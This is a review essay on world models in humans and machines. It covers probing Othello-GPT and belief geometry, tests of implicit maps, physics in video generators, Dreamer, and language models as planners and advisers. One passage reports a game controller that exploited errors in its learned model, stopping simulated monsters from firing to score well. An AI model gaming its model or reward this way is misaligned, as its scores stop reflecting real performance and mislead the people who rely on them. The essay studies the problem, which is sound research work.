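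*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the theory to driving and uses it in reverse, to estimate what a person attends to from their behaviour. A driver who pulls out in front of a car in the passing lane may have a valuation that gives too little weight to safety, or may have left that car out of the construal. An observer who assumes that the driver represented everything will attribute the behaviour to the valuation in both cases.

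### Simulations that are partial or inconsistent

A construal leaves things out but is still a proper transition function, whereas some human predictions don't fit any single transition function. Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) showed people short videos of moving objects and asked how likely certain events were to happen next. In three experiments, people gave higher probabilities to two events happening together than to one of those events happening at all. If someone gives "the ball hits the block and the block falls" a probability of 0.6 but "the block falls" a probability of 0.5, no probability distribution over states can assign both numbers, since the block falls in every future where both events happen.

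Ilona Bass and colleagues (2022) explain this error by partial simulation. On their account, people simulate only the parts of the scene that seem relevant. If a question mentions the ball, they include it in the simulation and see how the block could fall. If the question mentions only the block, they may leave the ball out. Each answer comes from a reasonable small model, but the wording determines which model the person builds. If so, people have no fixed set of probabilities for an observer to recover, at least in such scenes.

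People also overestimate how complete their mental models are. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. Most of them could operate a toilet, which requires knowing what the handle does but not how the mechanism in the cistern works.

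This evidence is compatible with using state spaces to describe human planning. The mazes and two-stage tasks have a few clearly marked states, and people plan in them roughly as the formalism describes. But researchers chose those states and displayed them on a screen, whereas in everyday problems people have to define the states themselves.

### Whether a way of dividing the world is a value

Aronowitz argues that the ways people divide up the world are part of what they value. She starts from the fact that the same decision can be framed in different ways. Someone deciding what to do tomorrow can begin with "work or relax?" or with "stay at home or go out?", and each question leads to a different decision problem. Her claim does not cover a robot in a hedge maze whose designer derived its states from its rewards. An observer might still guess such a robot's goal from its states, since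 it has to represent the height of the hedges if it was built to trim them, but not if it was built to find its way out.

She argues that people's states also carry information about values that an observer could not derive from their present goals. She thinks this removes any good reason to treat the state space as a mere reflection of values held elsewhere.

Aronowitz illustrates the practical difference with the example of Zaid, who does not care about birds but often makes plans with his brother, who does. Zaid gradually picks up his brother's habit of sorting things by how they affect birds. On the usual view, this distinction is useless for his goals and he should drop it. On Aronowitz's view, he now has some reason to start caring about birds, because that would make his values coherent, though she is not sure this verdict is intuitive. Coherence also gives him an equally good reason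 to give up the habit, so it does not determine which he should do.

She adds that old divisions may persist for a good reason, since rebuilding a state space after every change of mind would be risky and take a lot of effort. Mark Ho, Jonathan Cohen and Thomas Griffiths (2023) later found support for the point about effort: people avoid switching between simplified representations, as well as avoiding complicated ones. But the effort of switching can explain why old divisions persist without any appeal to values. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give people a ready-made new division that takes no effort to adopt, and see whether they still keep the old one.

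## Whether a trained generative model contains a state space

Experimenters who study mental models usually choose the states themselves, as in the mazes and the two-stage task. The designers of a network trained to predict text, moves or video don't specify its states. They divide the data into tokens, such as words or moves, and adjust millions of numbers in the network until it predicts the next token well. To find out whether the trained network has states, researchers must examine its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) or the pattern of its predictions.

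### From activations to a board

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and others introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Othello players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose in a line. Li's team trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of moves. The training data didn't include the rules or describe the board, yet the model learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy.

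This case fits the commutative diagram that Li and colleagues illustrate with the robot vacuum cleaner. In full, the diagram has seven parts.

| Part | Meaning | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world | The game as played |
| α, from W to X | The observation function, which turns the world into data | Writing down each move |
| f, from X to Y | The network, from input to output | From the moves so far to probabilities for the next one |
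| Z | Activations partway through, so that f consists of f₁ (from X to Z) and then f₂ (from Z to Y) | 512 numbers at each layer |
| M | A simplified world | The contents of the 64 squares |
| φ, from W to M | A direct description of the world | Looking at the board |
| g, from Z to M | A simple map that reads M from the activations | A weighted sum for each square |

The activations contain the world model M if, for every condition w of the world,

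g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

There are two ways to get the board state. One is to look at the board directly. The other is to write down the moves, run the network on them partway and use g to read the board from its activations. In practice, the two results agree only approximately. Both φ and g must be simple, because otherwise g could compute the board by itself. Researchers find g by probing: they train a simple function on activations from some games and test it on others.

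A probe can fail because it is trained to predict the wrong variables. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that linear probes read Othello-GPT's board much more accurately when they classify discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, than as black and white. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move. This is an exclusive or, which no weighted sum can compute.

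In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe may succeed because the answer was already in the input. Discs never leave an Othello board, so every square in the list of moves is occupied, and a probe that finds the empty squares reveals nothing about the network. The colour of a disc is harder to read from the list because it depends on all the later flips. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe g gives the same result when applied directly to the input.

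This condition excludes structure that was already present in the model's data. Counts of which words occur near each other contain rough information about where places are, since a city whose name often appears near "fjord" is probably in the north. A 2023 study found that simple probes could read places and dates from language models. Li and colleagues say more work is needed to show that the models learned this structure rather than just inheriting it from word statistics. The same problem occurs with physical data. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and speed, but five successive readings of the angle normally determine both. A network that takes those readings as input may seem to have discovered speed when its input already contained it.

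Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this worry into a measurement. The floor is the score that some simple part of the input would achieve, and the ceiling is the best score the whole input allows. The probe's result is then

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The scores are R² values, the fraction of the variation a prediction explains. In Garg's main test, a transformer combines the results of several scientific studies and has to infer how much the true effect varies between them. He probed for the total weight the studies should receive, first on data like the training data and then on data with noisier studies.

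| Data | Probe score | Floor | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Noisier studies | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 82% |

The raw score fell by more than a third, even though the network extracted as much of the available information as before. Garg also re-examined four well-known studies of language models, covering geography, Othello boards, truth and users' demographics. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

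A probe may also find a variable only because the model's output already contains it. For example, if a network is trained to label reviews as positive or negative, it is no surprise that a probe finds sentiment just before the output. A world model is "emergent" if no simple function can recover it from the output. Othello boards meet this definition because many different boards allow the same moves.

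Finally, the rest of the network may not use what the probe reads. A "causal" world model must predict some aspect of the output, even after someone changes the activations. The classic example is a network trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the writer's sentiment. Fixing this neuron at 0 made the network write negative text, and fixing it at 1 made it write positive text. Sentiment alone does not determine the next character, so this world model is causal but incomplete.

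Researchers test Othello-GPT by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's activations, so that the probe reads one disc as flipped, and then checking whether the predicted moves are legal on the edited board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) says these interventions show that the board information affects the predictions, even for boards that ordinary play could never reach. The paper objects to the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2023 inference from world models to a qualified form of understanding. The experiments show that the model represents the board and uses that representation, and calling it a world model adds no evidence about anything else.

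*MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the interventions across variants of the game. In one variant, a probe for ordinary Othello could edit boards about as well as the variant's own probe, although the two probes were only moderately similar. Comparing probes is therefore a poor way to predict the results of interventions.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A complete list of moves determines an Othello board, but most data leave the hidden state uncertain, so a good predictor needs beliefs about it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs in small transformers. The residual stream is the running set of activations that each layer reads and adds to. Their example is a source that repeats three steps: a 0, a 1, and a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point has to work out which step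 comes next.

| Digits so far | Belief that the next step is 0 / 1 / random | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit. A network that merged them would predict that digit equally well but would do worse one step later. An ideal predictor has to keep the same distinctions as the ε-transducer that Rosas and colleagues describe, here for a process without actions.

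Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a different three-state source, for which the correct beliefs about the current state form an intricate fractal in the triangle. They fitted a linear map from 64 activations in the transformer to the three probabilities, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal, even for inputs not used in the fitting. When they fitted the map to beliefs shuffled among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre, so the fitting does not produce the fractal by itself.

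For a second source, there were 36 possible beliefs about its hidden state, many of which gave the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues could see the full pattern only when they combined the activations of all layers.

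These sources had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two processes, also synthetic, that influence each other, and a linear probe recovered the beliefs about both with R² of at least 0.992. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that a hidden Markov model determines the whole language in the original experiments, so a transformer that can represent beliefs there will not necessarily do so in real text.

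The evidence from more natural text is thin. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched activations for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Such shapes can arise without beliefs, when several features each cover a different range of some ordinary variable. Both prediction and intervention supported the belief interpretation in only one group, and the paper calls its findings preliminary.

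### Same corner, same continuations

Another approach is to ignore the activations and test only which sequences a network allows, much as one can recover a model from an agent's choices without examining its internals. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a criterion from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with finitely many states in which the current state and the move determine the next state. In the smallest such system for a given set of valid sequences, every pair of states has a continuation that is valid from one but not the other.

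Suppose a taxi starts at the south-west corner of a small grid, with two streets running east–west and four running north–south.

| Route so far | Corner | Legal next moves | Is "east, east" legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, east | Northern street, second column | South, east, west | Yes |
| East, north | Northern street, second column | South, east, west | Yes |
| East, east, north | Northern street, third column | South, east, west | No |

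The first two routes end at the same corner, so a network with the right map must allow the same continuations after both. If it allows "east, east" after only one of them, it makes a compression error. The third route ends somewhere else. If the network allows "east, east" after both the second and the third, it makes a distinction error. Checking only the next move would miss this error, because the legal next moves are the same in every row.

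That check can mislead badly. In a version of Connect Four played on a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A network may therefore predict next moves almost perfectly without having any of the right states, even though perfect predictions would require them.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. They generated the routes as shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the length of each street, and random walks.

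| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression score | Share of true distinctions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths, lengths varied | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first network found the shortest path for 97% of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell below 10%. They also drew maps from the random-walk network's routes. To fit those routes, the maps had to include streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate as the network's gave a map much closer to the real one.

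The compression test is strict, however, because a pair of routes fails if the network allows even one continuation after one route but not the other. The network allows a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a chosen threshold, here 1%. The random-walk network failed this test half the time, yet it completed 74% of trips when three quarters of its turns were random. Telling places apart seems to have mattered more for rerouting than recognising the same place every time.

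On Othello, the network trained on synthetic games did well on both tests and one trained on championship games did poorly, although the two scored about the same on a probe and the next-move test. Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to general language models. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result may not hold for the models of 2026.

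Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, do without the threshold. They call a network sound if its top choice is legal after every legal sequence. Examples alone cannot in general teach a network exactly which sequences are valid, so they regard soundness as the most one can hope for. To disprove it, an adversary plays legal chess moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. None of the 24 networks they trained was sound. For one trained on 10 million random games, the results were:

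| How the adversary chooses its legal moves | Games in which the network makes an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The network's own favourite legal move | 17% |
| At random | 67% |
| To make the probed board as wrong as possible | 54% |
| To make an illegal reply as likely as possible | 97% |

Choosing moves to confuse the board probe worked less well than choosing them at random. This would be surprising if the network used the board that the probe reads to choose its moves, and Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the probed board has no causal role. The Othello interventions indicated that it did have one. The two findings are compatible, since they concern different games and networks, but a successful probe doesn't by itself show that the network uses the information being read.

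### What a network extrapolates

Suppose a few corners of the small grid have cafés, and the taxi network is given routes to some of them as examples. If "east, north" leads to a café, a network that uses the map should predict that "north, east" does too, because both routes end at the same corner. It should not extend that prediction to "east, east, north", which ends at a different corner. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on this idea. The test gives each state a random label, trains the network further on a small sample, and repeats this with many sets of labels. It then computes two scores. One measures how consistently the network gives the same answer for inputs in the same state, and the other measures how often it gives different answers for inputs in different states. On each, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

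A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same architecture scored 0.71 and 0.84 without training on games, so learning to predict moves had not improved either score. The trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board that had exactly the same legal moves as the correct one.

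In the main experiment, a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. An automated search for the formula that best fitted the transformer's predictions found a different one for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had been given the true state.

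*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to how coordinates were turned into tokens. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from data that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not accumulate. They also varied how many past positions the network received as input.

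| Past positions visible | Probe for the force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented Newton's forces when it had a short view and the ellipses Johannes Kepler used to describe orbits when it had a long one, and its predictions were more accurate with the long view. Liu and colleagues regard only the Newtonian version as a real mechanism. But in their data the sun has the same mass in every orbit, so a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and its ellipse, position and direction of travel determine its velocity. The two networks therefore use different variables for the same states. The difference would matter if a passing star disturbed the planet, because the ellipse would change but the law of force would not. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, which do not establish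 that the Newtonian network would pass the extrapolation test.

### Why the tests disagree

The results can differ, as in a hypothetical network for the small grid. Suppose its activations contain a strong signal for the legal next moves and a weak one for the taxi's exact corner. The network uses the route to compute each signal separately, and its output depends only on the strong one.

| Test | Result | Reason |
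|---|---|---|
| Probe for the corner | Pass | With enough examples, a probe can amplify the faint signal |
| Changing the faint signal | Fail | The output does not depend on it |
| Same and different continuations | Pass, if the legal moves are right after every route | The test looks only at what the network allows |
| Extrapolation from a few cafés | Probably fail | Further training relies on the strong signal, which is the same in the second and third columns |

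Real networks may not follow one coherent procedure. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that the Othello network relies instead on many separate rules of thumb. Li and colleagues allow for such mixtures. If the two routes through their diagram agree only approximately, they treat the world model as explaining only part of what the network does.

Whether a model tracks state can also depend on the inputs. A language model may keep track of where the objects are in a short story about boxes but lose track of the parties to a contract. Li and colleagues call a world model "local" if it works for only some conditions of the world, and they suspect that researchers will find only local world models in general-purpose systems. A test of such a system therefore has to specify which inputs it covers.

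## Using a learned generative model to choose actions

A network may track the right states and still be of little use for planning. *From Masks to Worlds* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses four learned distributions: the usual three for transitions, observations and rewards, and a fourth for whether the episode ends. A model trained only to continue recordings supplies only some of these.

| Part | What such a model supplies | What an agent also needs |
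|---|---|---|
| Actions | What usually happens next | What would happen after each action |
| Transitions | Good predictions one step ahead, on familiar inputs | Good predictions many steps ahead, wherever its plans lead |
| Valuation | How probable a future is | How good it is |

### Learning about actions from recordings

Suppose the owners of broken machines repaired 90% of them. Every repaired machine worked the next day, and none of the others did. A model trained on a log that leaves out the repairs will predict, correctly, that a broken machine has a 0.9 chance of working tomorrow. An owner who relies on this prediction will save the cost of a repair and be left with a broken machine. As Zhu explains, a passive predictor averages over the actions in its data:

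P(o′ | h) = Σ_a P(a | h) P(o′ | h, a)

The term P(a | h) describes the people in the recordings, not the agent now consulting the model.

The obvious remedy is to record the actions and learn P(o′ | h, a) directly. Unrecorded causes can still mislead the model, as in the skipper's log, unless the recorded actions were random. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained their models on 10,000 runs of a video game played with random actions. Random play doesn't reach the later parts of a difficult game, so for harder tasks they recommended repeating the cycle of acting, recording and retraining.

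Recordings with actions are scarce, while video is plentiful. An inverse dynamics model helps to combine the two. It estimates which action came between two observations, and it can learn this from a small labelled set. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of an action:

P(o′ | h, a) = P(o′ | h) P(a | h, o′) / P(a | h)

For leaving the machine alone, this is 0.9 × 0 / 0.1 = 0, which is correct. If every owner had repaired every machine, the denominator would be zero and the log would contain no information about leaving one alone. The method also assumes that different actions have different observable effects. Zhu adds that a passive model may predict a transition that no available action can produce.

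DeepMind's Genie learns from video without action labels. It finds a small set of "latent actions" that account for the changes between frames, and a user can then steer the generated video with them. Someone still has to find out which real command each latent action corresponds to. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video and then from fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in laboratories that were not in the training data could then use it to plan simple tasks, such as picking up and placing objects.

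### How errors grow over a rollout

A planner has to feed the model's predictions back into the model, a process called a rollout. If each step is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that all steps in a 100-step rollout are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

For continuous quantities, the accumulated error depends on how much the environment grows or shrinks an existing error at each step. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 1 mm, and each step multiplies the existing error by L. After n steps, the total error is 1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1) millimetres.

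| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.9 mm | 15 mm | 32 mm |
| 50 | 9.9 mm | 50 mm | 1.2 m |
| 100 | 10 mm | 100 mm | 138 m |

The first column corresponds to systems like a ball settling in a bowl, where small errors shrink over time, and the last to systems like a pencil balanced on its tip, where they grow. The same model error can therefore be harmless in one task and ruinous in another.

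The calculation is optimistic in assuming that the new error stays at 1 mm per step. A model is usually trained on true histories, but during a rollout its input is its own slightly wrong output. That input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the errors can grow as the rollout continues. Chu and colleagues therefore distinguish a predictor, which is good for one step, from a simulator, whose long rollouts obey the laws of the domain and change appropriately when the actions change.

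### Video generators and physical laws

Tian, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFoundry*, argue that plausible pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a persistent state behind them. Tests of physical law give more direct evidence. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated moving objects. According to *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), larger models still failed to extrapolate basic mechanics beyond their training range, and instead imitated the nearest training example. The paper also reports that one can read a scene's physical plausibility from the internal activity of video generators, even when their output breaks the relevant physical law.

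Newer benchmarks also find failures. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measured positions, angles and other quantities in videos from eight generators on 40 tasks, and found that smooth, coherent videos often failed the physical tests. *Principia* (2026) checks whether the quantities in a video keep the relations a physical law requires, and concludes that current generators do not enforce them.

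In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained better results by training on one kind of system. They fine-tuned six video generators on 5,206 videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The generators received the ceiling's motion as input, and the training objective contained no physics. Before fine-tuning, none of them could produce a normal swing.

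| Test | What the law requires | Generators that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance | The lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural frequency | 6 of 6 |
| Arc | The lamp stays on a circle, so it rises at both ends of its swing | 5 of 6 |
| Softening, after seeing 2 seconds of swing | Wide swings take longer: 7.1% longer from 60° than from 10° | 5 of 6 |
| Softening, from a single frame | The same | 1 of 6, in three runs out of four |

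The third row is the most surprising, because softening accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos. The generators also responded when the researchers intervened midway by halving, switching or stopping the shaking. The most accurate generator, Wan, followed the change correctly in 60 of 63 cases.

In the last row, the generator Hunyuan, which had the second-smallest error in the main test, left a lamp released at 60° hanging motionless in the air. After seeing two seconds of a true swing that ended in the same position, it continued the swing correctly. A single frame doesn't show the lamp's speed, but the lamp wouldn't stay there at any speed, so the missing information doesn't justify the error. Hunyuan had learned a good transition function but failed to infer the state to apply it to. An overall accuracy score would not distinguish this fault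 from a bad transition function, and the two need different fixes.

These results do not overturn those of Kang and colleagues. In their main test, Li, Wang and colleagues used new earthquakes, buildings and objects, but only one kind of system, shown as in the training videos, from a fixed angle against a black background. Wan also worked on new poses and scenes, and could make the lamp in a real photograph swing correctly. In an extension to a double pendulum and a rocking block, the generators learned sustained motion better than brief impacts, which were sometimes missing from rollouts. Such impacts may matter more than swings for a robot that has to grasp things.

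### Adding a valuation

A generative model's likelihood measures how probable a future is. In a video of a man on a ladder, the most probable continuation may be that he climbs down safely or, if he wobbles, that he falls. These probabilities don't measure which outcome is better, so the designer has to add a score that does.

Ha and Schmidhuber added a valuation function in two ways. Their agent has three parts: a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a network that predicts the next list given an action, and a very small controller that picks the action. In a car-racing game, the first two parts learned without reward information. Only the controller, with 867 parameters, used the game's score, and it trained in the real game. In a second game, where monsters throw fireballs, the predictor also learned to predict whether the agent would die at the next step. The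 score was then the number of steps survived, so the controller could train entirely inside the model.

In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they began to form. No movements have these effects in the real game. The controller was exploiting errors in the model, and its access to the model's internal state helped it do so.

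Selection alone produces some of this effect, even without a clever controller. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that all have a true value of 0, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. Searching more plans increases this overestimate, to about 3.2 for 1,000 plans.

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this problem by making the model more random. A setting called temperature controls how often the model samples less likely continuations. At a low temperature, it nearly always produces the most likely one. If a monster has a small chance of firing at each step, the most likely next step never includes a shot, so the model generates a game without fireballs. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 runs of the real game. A run lasts at most 2,100 steps, and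 an average of 750 steps counts as solving the game.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers that did best in the model did slightly worse in the game than acting at random, which gives about 210 steps. At a temperature of 1.15, training in the model gave a better average than the 820 steps of the best entry on the game's public leaderboard, though individual runs varied widely. Too much randomness, however, makes the model too hard to learn from. Because scores inside the model don't show how well a controller will do in the real game, a designer needs the real game to choose the temperature.

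For more complicated tasks, the score may also come from a learned model. Zhu mentions reward predictors and vision-language models, which can judge whether a video shows success. But in *Principia*'s tests, most vision-language models were close to chance at telling physically consistent videos from inconsistent ones, and the best was right 67% of the time. Such a model could therefore give the top score to a plan in which the robot's hand passes through the table.

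### Successes

In the car-racing game, Ha and Schmidhuber's controller averaged 632 points when it received only the compressed image. When it also received the predictor's internal state, it averaged 906, enough to solve the task and more than any earlier reported solution. The controller did no rollouts. The predictor's state helped because a state that is good for predicting the next image also contains information such as speed.

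The Dreamer programs, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, rely much more heavily on rollouts. Each program learns a latent state and predictors of the next state, the image and the reward, then improves its policy on sequences generated by the learned model. Chu and colleagues report that such methods can match or exceed model-free ones on Atari games, continuous control and Minecraft. DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples.

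DreamerV3's design limits both problems described above. Its imagined sequences are only about 15 steps long and start from situations the agent has encountered, and a learned value function estimates what comes afterwards. The table of growing errors shows little damage after 15 steps, even in the last column. The agent also keeps collecting experience in the real environment, so if its policy starts to exploit a mistake in the model, the next batch of experience contradicts that mistake.

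Dreamer 4 (2025) lacked that second protection because it learned Minecraft from recorded human play alone and improved its policy entirely inside the model. It still obtained diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts. It needed action labels for only a small part of the video to learn what the actions do, which supports the idea that a model can be learned mostly from passive data, with labelled data supplying the rest.

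Language models can serve as simulators too. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Shibo Hao and colleagues (2023) used one language model both to propose actions and to predict the state each would lead to, while a tree search kept track of the most promising sequences. On block-rearranging problems, a 33-billion-parameter model using this method outperformed GPT-4 reasoning step by step without a search. WebDreamer applies a similar idea to websites. Before clicking, the agent prompts a language model to describe what each click would do, which is useful because some clicks, such as confirming a purchase, are hard to undo.

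### When good forecasts give poor advice

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forecasting skill is a good guide to which language model to plan with. It used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. Eleven language models read reports on a game and answered three kinds of question: what will happen, what hidden traits and rules explain it, and what would change if someone edited the game, for example by destroying a city. The researchers could check answers to the last kind by running the same saved game with and without the edit.

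For each edit, they scored the predicted effects by

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the true effects)

A model that always predicts no effect scores 0. If destroying a city reduces population by 10 units and the model predicts a reduction of 25, the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero. Most predicted the direction of a change better than chance, but they predicted changes that were too large, and their forecasts typically changed as much for trivial edits as for important ones. A language model with a manual and tools scored +0.13.

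In a separate experiment, four models advised a fixed agent. The agent wrote a plan, received advice and revised the plan. The researchers played each plan out four times for 20 turns in 36 games, and compared the results with those of plans the agent had revised on its own.

| Adviser | Gain in game score | Forecasting | Hidden traits and rules | Effects of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.4 | 30% | 26% | 19% |
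| Claude Opus 5 | +1.3 | 34% | 20% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | +0.2 | 24% | 12% | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | −0.7 | 37% | 3% | 27% |

The percentages show how far each model got from a baseline towards an estimated ceiling. Kimi was the best forecaster of the four and the only adviser whose estimated effect was negative, but the 95% interval for every adviser's gain includes zero. Of the reported comparisons between advisers, only the 1.94-point difference between Opus and Kimi is clearly above zero. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that an adviser's usefulness is associated with understanding hidden traits and interventions. This is a guess, because there were only four advisers. Sol, which had the largest gain, also scored lowest overall on the effects of edits.

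There is firmer evidence that the advisers helped by suggesting plans worth trying. For each game, the researchers picked the best plan using two of its trial runs, then scored it on the other two. Adding the four advised plans to the candidates raised the score by 2.36 points, with an interval from 0.80 to 4.19. When the researchers used the advisers' own forecasts to pick the plan, no adviser produced a clear gain, so the game engine was still the better simulator for choosing among plans.

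In one game, Opus gave good advice even though its forecast was wrong. The agent had read "probability of loss 1.00" to mean that it was certain to lose two of its cities. Opus pointed out that this was the probability of losing a city if someone attacked it, and recommended spending the remaining gold on defenders. With that change, an average of 3.75 cities survived instead of 1.75. But Opus had forecast a score between 132 and 174 for the original plan, which scored between 83 and 111.

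### What the model should predict

Researchers disagree about what a world model should be trained to predict. Some want it to generate complete observations, and Bai and colleagues call this generative part the foundation of a world model. Yann LeCun proposed the main alternative in 2022, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of the next observation. He argues that a model trained to predict every pixel must devote capacity to details that are unpredictable and irrelevant to decisions, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. In *Critiques of World Models* (2025), Eric Xing and colleagues propose a third approach that combines several levels of representation, some continuous and some made of discrete symbols like words, with a generative objective that ties them to observations.

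LeCun acknowledges a weakness in his approach. If the model produces its own prediction targets, it can make prediction easy by giving every observation the same representation. Zhu describes a recent remedy, LeWorldModel, which pushes the representations towards a spread-out, bell-shaped distribution. This prevents total collapse, but representations that vary can still be useless. Suppose the two-door problem also has a clock ticking on the wall. The clock's next position is perfectly predictable, while the first growl is equally likely to come from either door. A model trained to favour predictable features could represent the clock and leave out the growl.

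LeCun also accepts that a JEPA cannot easily produce the observation itself, which makes its predictions harder for people to inspect. Bai and colleagues concede that even a powerful generator needs memory and a way to respond to actions. Xing and colleagues agree with LeCun that an agent should reason over abstract states, but they object to training those states without requiring them to account for the data.

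The existing successes don't settle the matter. V-JEPA 2 plans with abstract predictions and DreamerV3 learns its latent states partly by reconstructing images, but they also differ in data, size and tasks. MuZero predicts only what its decisions require, not images or their representations. The lamp experiment counts somewhat against LeCun, since video generators learned an effect that made up less than 1% of the motion. But the training videos had black backgrounds, without the sort of clutter that he expects to cause trouble.

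An experiment that restores the background clutter could decide between the views of LeCun and of Xing and colleagues. Researchers could train three models of equal size on the same videos of the lamp, with the same record of how the ceiling moved. The models would differ only in what they predict: full images, abstract representations, or both. The same planner would then use each model to bring the lamp to rest by moving the ceiling. If LeCun is right, the full-image model should get worse as the researchers add moving leaves to the background, and the abstract model should not. The researchers would then change the task, without retraining the models, so that success depended on a small light on the lamp that flickers unpredictably. If Xing and colleagues are right, the abstract model should fail at this second task because it has discarded the light, and the model that predicts both should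 do well at both tasks.
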